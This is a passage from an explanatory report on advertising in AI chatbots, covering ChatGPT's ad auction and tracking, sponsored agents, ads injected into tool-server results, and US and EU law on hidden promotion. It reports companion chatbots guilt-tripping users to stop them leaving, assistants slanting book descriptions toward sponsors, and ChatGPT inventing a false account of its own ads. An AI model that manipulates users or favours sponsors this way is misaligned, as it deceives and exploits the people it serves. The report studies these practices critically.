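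OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics* describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but in the usual version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The highest product wins, and the winner pays just enough to have beaten the runner-up:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{runner-up's bid} \times \text{runner-up's relevance}}{\text{winner's relevance}}$$

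Suppose one shoe company bids $5 a click and its ad has a relevance of 0.4, while another bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.8. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the first a score of 2.0 and the second 2.4, so the second wins and pays $2.50 a click. Awan's own example is a small company that makes shoes for people whose feet differ in size, which can beat a richer rival if it suits the user better.

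How well this protects users depends on what goes into the relevance score. AdExchanger reports that the orchestrator assesses an ad's value to the user first, and its value to the advertiser only if it passes that test. Some of the checks seem to serve users. For instance, OpenAI wouldn't show a car-rental ad to a traveller who plans to drive their own car. But Awan also said that the system learns which brands a person prefers from models that predict clicks and purchases. A nervous beginner may be more likely than other runners to click on an ad that promises to prevent injuries, and a click model would count that ad as a good match.

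The accounts also differ on which part of the system makes the final decision. AdExchanger reports that the orchestrator does, whereas EconoTimes reports that an auction tool determines placement and price.

### Personal data and tracking

Because the orchestrator uses past chats, an ad doesn't have to relate to the conversation it appears in. Awan described someone who planned a hiking trip and, a few days later, saw an ad for discounted hiking shoes while asking ChatGPT how to revise a work email. An "About this ad" panel shows users why they saw an ad. Users can turn off personalisation, and people in Switzerland and the European Economic Area don't get personalised ads for now.

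Advertisers can also use their own data. The news site 404 Media tested this by buying two ads in ChatGPT that told users OpenAI was hiring people to read chats. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, an advertiser can upload email addresses and phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to accounts. A list needs more than 25,000 matches before the advertiser can target it, and OpenAI doesn't reveal who matched. The minimum prevents a company from singling out one person, but it would still allow a lender to reach 30,000 people who had once asked it for a loan. Turning off personalisation doesn't stop ads based on the current conversation.

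After a user clicks an ad, OpenAI can follow what they do on the advertiser's website. A blogger called Buchodi recorded traffic from the phones of consenting users and described it in *How ChatGPT serves ads*. Each ad link carried an encrypted code. Tracking software on the advertiser's site saved the code in a cookie for 30 days and reported to OpenAI which products the visitor looked at. OpenAI needs this kind of data to favour the clicks most likely to end in an order.

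### Weak sales and the pull towards the answer

ChatGPT's ads don't yet sell much. Digiday cites a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who found that 0.37% of visits from paid ChatGPT ads to American online shops ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17% of visits from paid Google Search ads. Visits from ChatGPT ads brought in an average of $0.89 each, compared with $2.45 for Google ads.

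OpenAI recommends that advertisers start by bidding $3 to $5 a click. A shop that paid $3 for each of 1,000 visits would spend $3,000 and bring in $890. The actual return may be better, because winning bidders often pay less than they bid and some visitors buy later or on another device. Tracking errors also affect the figures.

OpenAI and its partners give more favourable numbers. OpenAI mentions a shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, but a single success chosen by the company selling the ads is weak evidence. The ad company Criteo says its ChatGPT traffic converts at about one and a half times the rate of other referral channels, according to Digiday's *Ad tech is lining up behind OpenAI (it's been here before)*. Criteo also sells these ads, and its comparison is with other referral channels rather than Google Search.

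Unpaid recommendations seem to do better than ads. Qiu and Mei cite another study by Kaiser and Schulze, of 973 online shops over 12 months, in which visitors who came from ChatGPT without an ad bought more often than those who came from paid ads on social media. This would fit with people trusting the assistant's answer more than the ad below it. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, active promotion by the assistant also worked far better than first place alone. Letting advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI has promised not to do, may therefore be the most profitable change it could make.

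So far OpenAI has responded by changing how it sells ads. By the end of August, most campaigns used click-based or outcome-optimised bidding, which gives OpenAI a reason to find the people and moments most likely to produce a sale. This bidding doesn't require any change to the assistant's answers, but it means the company now collects data it could use to work out which answers lead to sales.

### Sponsored agents and requests from partners

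In September, OpenAI introduced ads that open a chat with a brand-sponsored agent when a user clicks on them. The agent answers from material the brand has chosen, such as a product list or help pages. Colleen Coulter, who leads OpenAI's ad solutions team, described these agents as the future of advertising in AI, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*.

A sponsored agent doesn't break the promise of answer independence, since the promise covers only ChatGPT's own answers. Users also choose to start the chat and can see which brand is behind it, as they would with a salesperson. But they may trust the agent as they trust ChatGPT, because both are chats inside the same product. Labels alone may not prevent this, since they did little to protect people in the book experiment. The brand also controls the source material, so it can easily leave things out. A shoe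 company, for example, has no reason to include a rival's cheaper pair.

Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation, said partners wanted some things that "we just can't" do, AdExchanger reports, but he gave no examples. OpenAI refuses to give advertisers reports that show which prompts led to their ads, according to Vijaye Raji, its chief technology officer for applications. After advertisers complained that they couldn't aim ads at particular people, OpenAI let them upload contact lists.

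Samantha Jacobson, another OpenAI executive, said in October that the company would protect trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* responds that people will judge the pledge by what happens when the $2.5 billion target gets harder to hit. By the calculation above, OpenAI has already missed that target. The ad formats it adds in 2027 will be better evidence of whether it keeps the pledge than what its executives said while the target still looked reachable.

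### OpenAI's evidence on trust

In March, six weeks after the first ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few users dismissed ads. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". It published no figures with either statement and didn't explain how it measures trust.

OpenAI is well placed to produce better evidence because many eligible users still see no ads. It could compare similar users with and without ads, provided it chose the groups at random, and publish how often each group came back and how much each trusted the answers.

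Even good results on such measures wouldn't rule out manipulation. People in the book experiment were just as satisfied when the assistant steered them as when it only put the sponsored book first. A low dismissal rate is also ambiguous, because people rarely close ads they haven't noticed.

Some people did react to the idea of ads. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI and warned in the *New York Times* of "manipulating users in ways we don't have the tools to understand". Anthropic, which has promised to keep Claude ad-free, mocked the idea in Super Bowl commercials. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and its daily users rose by 11% after the game, according to figures quoted by AdExchanger. But a Super Bowl commercial brings in new customers whatever its message, and these figures don't show how many people left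 ChatGPT.

### What independent checks have found

No independent audit appears to have found that payment changes a live assistant's answers, but none appears to have been thorough enough to rule it out.

The closest published work covers where ads appear. In *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues say they know of only one audit of deployed chatbot ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) by Emma Lurie and colleagues. They cite it for the finding that ChatGPT shows ads below the response, separate from the generated text.

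In Buchodi's recordings, too, the ads arrived as separate items in the data stream, each with its own brand name, picture and link, while the answer was still coming in. The ads were sometimes poorly matched to the conversation. On one account, questions about the Great Wall and the Forbidden City for a trip to Beijing brought up an ad for the delivery service Grubhub headed "Get Chinese Food Delivered".

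These findings support OpenAI's description of how it delivers ads, but separate delivery doesn't prove that the answers would be the same without ads. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to describe large advertisers more favorably, the ads would still arrive as separate items. Nobody has reported any sign of such training. To detect it, an outsider would have to compare many answers from before and after a company began to advertise, or from accounts with and without ads.

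Some of the outside checks that OpenAI has announced serve advertisers. The measurement firms DoubleVerify and IAS are running pilots to verify that ads don't appear in unsuitable conversations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. The pilots may also keep ads away from people in distress, but they don't test whether ChatGPT's answers are slanted.

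Asking ChatGPT is not a reliable way to learn how its advertising works. When a reporter asked it in February why she saw no ads, it replied that ads appeared only on phones and produced a chart to explain this. OpenAI told AdExchanger that the claim was false.

### Other companies' assistants

OpenAI's rivals earn from sellers in several ways, and most of them show no paid product inside the answer. The table relies mainly on the official documents that Qiu and Mei examined in May 2026, and some products may have changed since.

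| Assistant | Paid ads | Other commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes, in some markets within the AI Overview itself | Google's main business is search advertising |
| Gemini app | No ad product documented | Same owner |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | Purchases through Copilot Checkout |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed | Conversations help choose ads on Meta's other services |
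| Amazon Rufus | Yes | Amazon sells the products it recommends |
| Grok (xAI) | No ad product documented | Elon Musk has proposed paid suggestions |
| Perplexity | Paused in autumn 2025 | Purchases inside the assistant |

Google has gone furthest in putting ads and generated text in the same space. Maier and colleagues note that Google brought ads to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. Advertisers don't bid separately for these ad slots, because their ordinary search campaigns are already eligible. Google shows the ads to all users by default, whereas ChatGPT subscribers can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan.

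Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use conversations with its assistant to personalise ads. It said it would leave out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. Someone who tells Meta AI about a sore knee after a run might get shoe ads on Instagram if Meta treats the remark as being about sport rather than health. The user would be unlikely to connect the ad to the conversation.

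Rufus is a shop's assistant, so people can expect it to sell. The flight-booking assistant tested by Wu and colleagues was in a similar position, since it worked for the website. Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that marketers would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. This would put sponsored recommendations inside the answer, which OpenAI has promised not to do.

Perplexity tried something in between. From late 2024 it sold sponsored follow-up questions, which appeared among its suggestions for what to ask next, while its own model wrote the answers. An advertiser could thus influence what people asked without touching a single answer. Li's experiment suggests why this matters: a question about the sponsored product's main strength was enough to change which product customers ended up with. Perplexity stopped before anyone had published a test of its version. It paused its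 ad business in autumn 2025, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?*

### Ads that reach AI agents through their tools

An assistant can receive ads even if its maker sells none. Many assistants use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to call outside tools such as a flight search. The program that provides the tools, called an MCP server, returns results that the model reads before it answers. Whoever runs the server can put ads in those results.

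In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues measured how often servers that provide tools to AI assistants carry advertising. They contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 responded and listed their tools. They then sent test queries to the tools that only read information, and had language models check suspicious results for ads. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57%. Of these, 226 returned ads in response to the queries, and the rest only mentioned ads in their descriptions. Of 122,656 tool packages that people can install on their own computers, 52 served ads.

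When the researchers could identify who had placed an ad, it was nearly always the server's operator. Most of these ads were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys something. The server might have shown the same results without a commission, so the commission doesn't prove that the results were biased.

The ads changed with the query. When the researchers repeated a query, they got almost the same ads. When they kept the subject but added an intention to buy or asked a narrower question, the overlap between the two sets of ads fell by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. But there was little information about the ads, and it didn't adapt to the query.

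| What the agent could see about an ad | Share of 6,499 ads |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Reason for showing the ad | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

About 65% of the links also hid their destination, mostly behind a redirect on the operator's own site.

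The missing labels matter because they can affect what a model buys. In the mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues, models were less likely to buy products tagged "Sponsored", but a model can't respond this way to an ad that looks like an ordinary result. Even when an ad is labelled, the model may leave the label out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard tag for each paid item, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes. The tag would include the advertiser's name, the reason the item appeared and the link's destination. The system would rely on operators declaring their ads honestly, though the researchers suggest checking the declarations against the links.

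This is direct evidence that paid content gets into what live agents can read. The study ended at the server's reply, so it doesn't show whether the content changes the agents' advice. The 0.57% figure also measures the share of servers with ads, which may differ from their share of use. One popular shopping tool could deliver more ads than thousands of servers that nobody calls. The true number of servers with ads is probably higher than the study found, since nearly 160,000 addresses required a login.

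### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companies can have reasons besides advertising to prolong a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, reply when a user says goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of about 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some chatbots made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss. The researchers found no such replies on the sixth app, Flourish, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

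The researchers also tested these tactics in experiments with American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

These apps rely heavily on subscriptions and in-app purchases, though some also carry ads, so the study doesn't separate the effects of advertising from those of the other revenue sources. It also can't show that a company trained its chatbot to behave this way, because the model may have picked up clingy goodbyes from fiction.

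People who recognised the tactics as manipulative were also more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. A company that counted only the messages sent after the goodbye would have missed this effect and judged the tactics a success.

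## Laws on hidden advertising and manipulation by AI

A company that hid a payment for a recommendation would probably break the law in the United States, the European Union and Britain, even if an AI assistant made the recommendation. All three banned disguised advertising long before assistants existed. Their laws work less well against an accurate answer that favours a sponsor without naming it.

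### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires proof of intent, so the FTC wouldn't have to decide whether a language model can intend to manipulate anyone.

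The FTC has explained several times how section 5 applies to disguised ads. In 2002, its staff told search engines to mark paid results clearly. In 2013, the staff repeated this advice, adding that ranking a result higher because of a payment is a form of advertising and that voice assistants should disclose paid results aloud. In 2015, the commissioners adopted a policy that an ad that looks like other content can be deceptive even if every claim about the product is true, because people trust advice more when they think it is independent.

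These documents set out the FTC's reading of the law and don't bind companies by themselves. The 2015 policy appears to remain in effect, but some of the guidance on chatbots has reportedly been deleted. In *The Luring Test* (2023), FTC lawyer Michael Atleson wrote that people should know if a chatbot is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship. A year later he warned about companies that exploit people's attachment to chatbots. In a letter to OpenAI and other companies, the Democratic senator Edward Markey describes the later warning and a staff paper on advertising to children as "now-deleted" (Markey, 2026). The deletions don't change section 5, but they suggest that the agency may be less keen to use it against these practices.

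The FTC is still doing some work on the subject. In September 2025, it opened a study of companion chatbots. The study covers safety testing and the use of personal information, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.

### Three answers to the runner

If the runner with $100 and a bad knee sees a labelled ad below the assistant's answer, the ad is lawful as long as people notice and understand the label and the ad's claims are true. Beyond true claims, the law requires only that people can recognise the ad, so it offers little protection where a label fails to undo the persuasion, as in the book experiment. Companies also have a reason to keep labels discreet. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked for carried an ad disclosure.

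If the assistant instead recommends the sponsor's shoe and hides the payment, the FTC has a strong case. In 2020, it settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and called its rankings objective. The FTC alleged that lenders could pay for a better position, and LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. An assistant that hides a sponsor does much the same thing. The case against OpenAI would be even stronger, because it has promised answer independence and breaking that promise could be deceptive in itself. A voluntary safeguard therefore has some legal force once a company advertises it.

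The hardest case is a truthful answer that dwells on the cushioning of the sponsor's $160 shoe and leaves out two cheaper pairs. If the assistant conceals the payment, the 2015 policy still applies. Even if it labels the shoe as sponsored, the FTC treats half-truths as deceptive, such as calling a list "the best shoes for beginners" after considering only sponsors. But in a 1984 case against the tractor maker International Harvester, the FTC decided that leaving out information isn't deceptive if the omission implies nothing false, though it can be unfair.

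The unfairness test might apply when an assistant leaves shoes out of its recommendations because of a sponsor. Small losses can count as substantial when many people suffer them, and a million runners losing $60 each would lose $60 million in total. But the FTC would have to prove that the sponsorship caused these losses, which requires knowing what the assistant would have recommended without it.

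Penalties are also weak. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company disobeys. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. When a company weighs a $6 commission against the chance of getting caught, the threat of a first FTC case adds little to the fear of losing users.

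States have their own consumer protection laws and have been more active. In June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, and New York's subpoena sought records on its advertising, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). In October, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), which reports these accusations, doesn't mention ads among the claims.

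### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU has a law specifically against manipulation by AI. Article 5 of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
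3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A distorting effect is enough to trigger the ban, even if the company didn't intend it. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. This matches what Williams and colleagues found when they trained a model on users' ratings. The Act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a guilt trip could count.

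The main obstacle is the requirement that the harm be significant. Under the guidelines, the harm can be financial or psychological, and its significance depends partly on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether they can reverse it. The assistants in the book experiment arguably met the first three conditions, because they used deceptive instructions and changed what many people chose. But a disappointing $7 book isn't significant harm to a reader, and an extra $60 for shoes probably isn't either. A regulator could argue that small losses become significant when they affect millions of people, though under the preamble, common and lawful advertising practices aren't harmful manipulation in themselves.

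A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, which would be easy to show in some cases. The guidelines give the example of aiming ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas. An assistant that suggests a sponsored payday loan to someone who can't pay the rent is close to that example. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

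### European consumer law and ad labels

Ordinary consumer law is probably a better tool against slanted shopping advice. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing which ones are ads or rank higher because of a payment. This rule applies regardless of the harm caused. The directive's definition of ranking covers any technology, so the rule should apply to an assistant that answers a request for running shoes, although a court would have to confirm that such a request is a "search query".

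The directive also covers some truthful answers. A trader may not mislead people through the overall presentation of an offer, even if the facts are correct, and this includes misleading them about the motive for the commercial practice. An answer that favours a sponsor but is presented as neutral advice seems to fall under this rule. A regulator would need to show that the answer was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, but not that the harm was significant.

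The Digital Services Act has stricter rules on design and advertising. Online platforms must not deceive or manipulate people through interface design, though this rule does not apply to practices the consumer directive already covers. Platforms must also label each ad, name who paid for it and explain the main reasons a user is seeing it. They may not target ads using profiles based on sensitive data such as health or religion, or show profile-based ads to users they know to be minors.

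These rules probably don't cover a private conversation with ChatGPT, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public, and an assistant's answer goes to one person. ChatGPT's search feature is more likely to count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for a "very large" search engine. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it as one.

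Designation would require OpenAI to assess the risks of its service, pay for yearly independent audits, keep a public archive of its ads and give approved researchers access to data. The rules on manipulative design, labels and profiling would still not apply, because they cover only online platforms.

The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, so new duties are unlikely to apply before 2028.

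In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading presentation and hidden commercial intent. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. The FTC has no comparable power to fine a company for a first offence.

### Markey's questions to seven companies

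In January 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its ads, Markey wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI. He asked whether they had made any commercial agreements that would influence their chatbots' training or recommendations, and whether they had tested the recommendations for manipulation. In his letter to OpenAI, he raised the possibility that someone could discuss a crisis with ChatGPT, see no ads at the time, and later see ads informed by that conversation.

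The companies had until 12 February to reply, and no written replies appear to be public. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company's principles were "designed to protect trust rather than optimize for engagement", according to The Verge Today. OpenAI began showing ads three days before the deadline. The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* reports that Google kept denying it wanted ads in Gemini, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, said they "have to be handled very carefully".

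OpenAI has since partly answered the crisis question by saying that it uses only "nonsensitive information" from past chats to choose ads. Its promise of answer independence also addresses paid recommendations. But that promise is about ads, and doesn't clearly rule out a deal Markey asked about, in which a seller pays OpenAI to train ChatGPT more heavily on the seller's material.

### The proposed ban on chatbot ads to minors

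Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March. The version amended in August (U.S. Senate, *Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026) applies when a company knows, or should know from the circumstances, that a user is under 18. The company may not set up its chatbot to advertise to that user. It also may not have the chatbot recommend a product if a financial connection with the seller materially affects the recommendation's "weight or credibility".

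That phrase closely follows the FTC's guides on paid endorsements, which require disclosure of such connections. But the bill would ban the recommendation even if it were labeled. The bill's findings also mention steering that comes from a model's training, so the ban seems meant to cover more than ads inserted into an answer.

The rule on paid recommendations, though, applies only when the seller has a financial connection to the company that makes or runs the chatbot. If an ad comes through an outside tool, as in the study by Pouryousef and colleagues, the tool's operator may earn the commission and the chatbot's maker nothing, in which case the rule wouldn't apply.

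Other parts of the bill would limit the ways a chatbot can manipulate users. A chatbot couldn't use a minor's personal information from earlier sessions, and by default a session would end after 12 hours without a message or after three days in total. The chatbot also couldn't send push alerts, reward frequent use or start conversations. The bill would protect employees from retaliation for reporting violations, which matters because outsiders can rarely see how a company trains its models.

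Violations would count as breaches of an FTC rule, for which the maximum fine is over $50,000 each. If every paid recommendation counted as a separate violation, a chance of about 1 in 8,000 of paying the maximum would be enough to cancel out the expected gain from a $6 commission. Courts can set much lower fines, but this is still a far stronger deterrent than section 5 alone. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), the original bill also allowed private lawsuits. The Senate Commerce Committee removed that right before approving the bill unanimously on 5 August, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

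The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that separate rules for minors push companies to check everyone's age by collecting identity documents or face scans. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* reports that the group would rather give all users the same protections. Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, supports the bill and defends its lack of mandatory age checks, pointing out that federal courts have struck down similar child-safety laws that required them.

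The ban on ads would change little for ChatGPT, since OpenAI already avoids showing ads to users it believes are minors. It could matter more for other companies' products. In August, the Center for Digital Democracy (2026), a campaign group, examined AI products from nine companies and judged seven "confirmed or likely" to show ads in chats or use chats to target ads.

### Other bills and new state laws

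The table lists the bill with related American measures. The federal entries also draw on eWeek and Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights*, and the state entries on the Associated Press and The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026).

| Measure | Relevant rules | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Privacy Act (federal) | Bans ads and paid recommendations to minors in chatbots | Approved by a Senate committee in August 2026; not law |
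| COPPA 2.0 (federal) | Bans individually targeted ads to children and teenagers under 17 | Passed by the Senate and House in different forms by June 2026; not law |
| CHATBOT Act (federal) | Gives parents controls over minors' use of chatbots | Awaiting action in a Senate committee |
| New York S9051B | Bans flattery, emotional appeals and other "unsafe" chatbot features for minors | Signed in October 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
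| California chatbot law | Requires risk assessments and independent audits for child safety | Signed in September 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version of Markey's bill would have support from both parties. Democrats will also control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the Senate and House disagree about how strict child-safety laws should be. Several senators have called the House's package "toothless", Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.

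State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). New York's new law is mainly about companionship, but it could restrict advertising by accident. A covered chatbot may not present opinions as its own to a minor or use details of the minor's personal life from more than 12 hours earlier. Telling a 15-year-old "I love these shoes" could break the law, whether or not anyone had paid for the endorsement. Some customer service bots are exempt. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, told the Associated Press that parts of the law are vague about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

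All these measures focus on minors. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, most of the people who received payday loan suggestions were adults in financial trouble, and American law has no equivalent protection for them.

### Influence with nothing to label

Some commercial influence falls outside all of these laws. In Barcay's example, a job-seeker asks about an interview and the assistant talks about clothes because that topic brings in more ad revenue. The advice is true and names no brand. No retailer has paid for this particular answer, so it is hard to call it an ad under the FTC's 2015 policy.

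The other laws don't fit much better. She may have missed useful advice about the interview, but an unfairness case requires substantial injury and the AI Act requires significant harm. The hidden motive could count as misleading under the EU's consumer directive, but a regulator would have to connect it to a decision about buying something. Even if she were 17, Markey's bill would apply only if the assistant recommended a product and had a financial tie to its seller.

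The same problem arises with Li's one-sided questions, where a payment may exist but the final recommendation is consistent with the shopper's own truthful answers. Preference shaping over several months would be even harder to prove.

Regulators, unlike outside researchers, can demand contracts, system prompts and records of what a company rewarded in training. Similar documents revealed the weights in Facebook's feed and the argument at Google about ad targets. If a company had written down that answers about clothes earn more and trained its assistant accordingly, a regulator could learn the motive from those records rather than infer it from the assistant's answers.

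### A duty of loyalty

A more ambitious proposal is to make the company legally responsible for giving advice that serves the user's interests. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin compared online companies with doctors and lawyers. People have to trust these professionals with personal information and can't easily check their work, so the law requires the professionals to act in their clients' interests. Balkin argued that companies that invite similar trust should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

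Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They want designers to minimise conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain and put the user first. An assistant under such a duty could still show a labelled ad below its answer, but it couldn't leave out the cheaper shoes or bring up clothes to benefit a sponsor. The duty would therefore cover influence even when the assistant says nothing false and there is no product to label.

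*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan and David Pozen, opposes making technology companies owe their users a duty of loyalty. Khan became head of the FTC two years later. Many large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe a duty of loyalty to shareholders. If users would be better off spending less time on Facebook, its directors can't be fully loyal to both users and shareholders. A doctor may also earn more from unnecessary treatment, but Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook's conflict is much deeper, because its whole business depends on collecting data and selling attention. They feared that a vague duty would leave this business intact and draw support away from stronger measures, such as breaking companies up.

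Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. Shareholders can't demand that a company sell contaminated food, and if the law forbade disloyalty to users, they couldn't demand that either. A 2019 bill in New York would have stated that the duty to users came before the duty to shareholders, but it didn't pass.

This reply addresses the legal conflict but not the worry that courts would interpret the duty narrowly to protect the business model. That worry is smaller for assistants than for Facebook. OpenAI earns little of its revenue from ads, and its existing ads don't depend on slanting answers, so a strict duty wouldn't destroy its business. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects against those of shareholders. However, users can't sue to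 enforce that requirement, and Google and Meta are ordinary corporations.

Courts alone are unlikely to create such a duty for assistants. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for customers while taking commissions from the lenders owed those customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. But it found one customer's loan agreement unfair under a separate credit law, partly because of the size of the hidden commission.

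A shop's own assistant, such as Amazon's Rufus, resembles a car dealer, while ChatGPT is closer to an independent adviser, particularly given OpenAI's promise. A law could reasonably require loyalty from general assistants and only clear disclosure from a shop's. It would have to define loyalty narrowly enough to enforce, since nobody can say which running shoe is best for every beginner. A ban on letting sellers' payments influence the advice would be easier to apply than a duty to give the best advice, because a regulator could check for violations in the company's contracts and training records.

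## Keeping advertising separate from the answer

A company can design its assistant so that advertisers' payments cannot influence its answers, and a regulator would then not have to prove that they did. OpenAI's Asad Awan has described ChatGPT's ads as visually and technically separate from its answers, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. There are several ways to separate ads from answers, and each blocks a different kind of influence.

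### What each kind of separation blocks

| Separation | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A visible label | Users mistaking the ad for advice | Slant in the rest of the answer |
| An ad chosen only after the answer is written | The winning ad changing that answer | Changes to later answers, if the ad stays in the chat |
| An answering model that never sees advertisers' data | Instructions to favour a sponsor | Favouritism learned in training |
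| Training data and rewards that exclude ad results | Learning which answers lead to clicks or sales | Managers releasing whichever version earns more |
| Separate teams and targets | Ad managers asking for a more commercial assistant | Pressure from an executive responsible for both |
| No ads | Advertisers paying for a place beside or in the answer | Commissions, the company's own products, web pages written to sway the model |

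Labels had little effect in the book experiment because the assistant also slanted its descriptions of the unlabelled books. Keeping advertisers' data from the model would have prevented the slanting, since a model can't favour a sponsor for money without information about who the sponsor is. The models in the flight test had that information only because the system prompt included it.

However, an assistant with no access to the ads can't answer a user who asks, "Is the shoe in that ad any good?" One compromise is to show the model an ad only when the user asks about it, and to remove it before the next question.

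Training is harder to keep separate from advertising. OpenAI states that it optimises answers for "what's most helpful to you", but a company could count a completed purchase as evidence that an answer helped. A stricter promise would list the data that may not be used in training, such as ad clicks and advertisers' sales and spending. The company would lose some useful information, since a returned pair of shoes, for example, can reveal a bad recommendation.

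Separate models also don't imply separate teams. In a job advertisement titled *Software Engineer, Ad Formats*, OpenAI asks for someone to work closely with the product, design and research staff on ads that "feel native to the core ChatGPT experience". The people who build the ads and the people who build the assistant evidently talk to each other, which isn't sinister, since somebody has to fit the ads into the app.

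### The wall at newspapers

For much of the twentieth century, leading American newspapers kept the people who wrote the news apart from those who sold the ads. Journalists compared the arrangement to the separation of church and state. Advertisers could buy space in the paper but were supposed to have no say over the articles.

Some publications kept advertising separate from editorial decisions better than others. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, 2006) compared fund companies' advertising with the funds that five publications recommended. Three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend funds from companies that had advertised more. The study found no such link at the other two publications, both newspapers. The magazines' readers probably lost little, because the favoured funds later did about as well as those the magazines would otherwise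 have picked.

In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Graham Beattie and colleagues found a bias that could do more damage. American newspapers gave less coverage to car safety recalls when the manufacturer had advertised with them regularly over the previous two years. Competition for readers reduced this bias, but competition with online platforms for advertising increased it.

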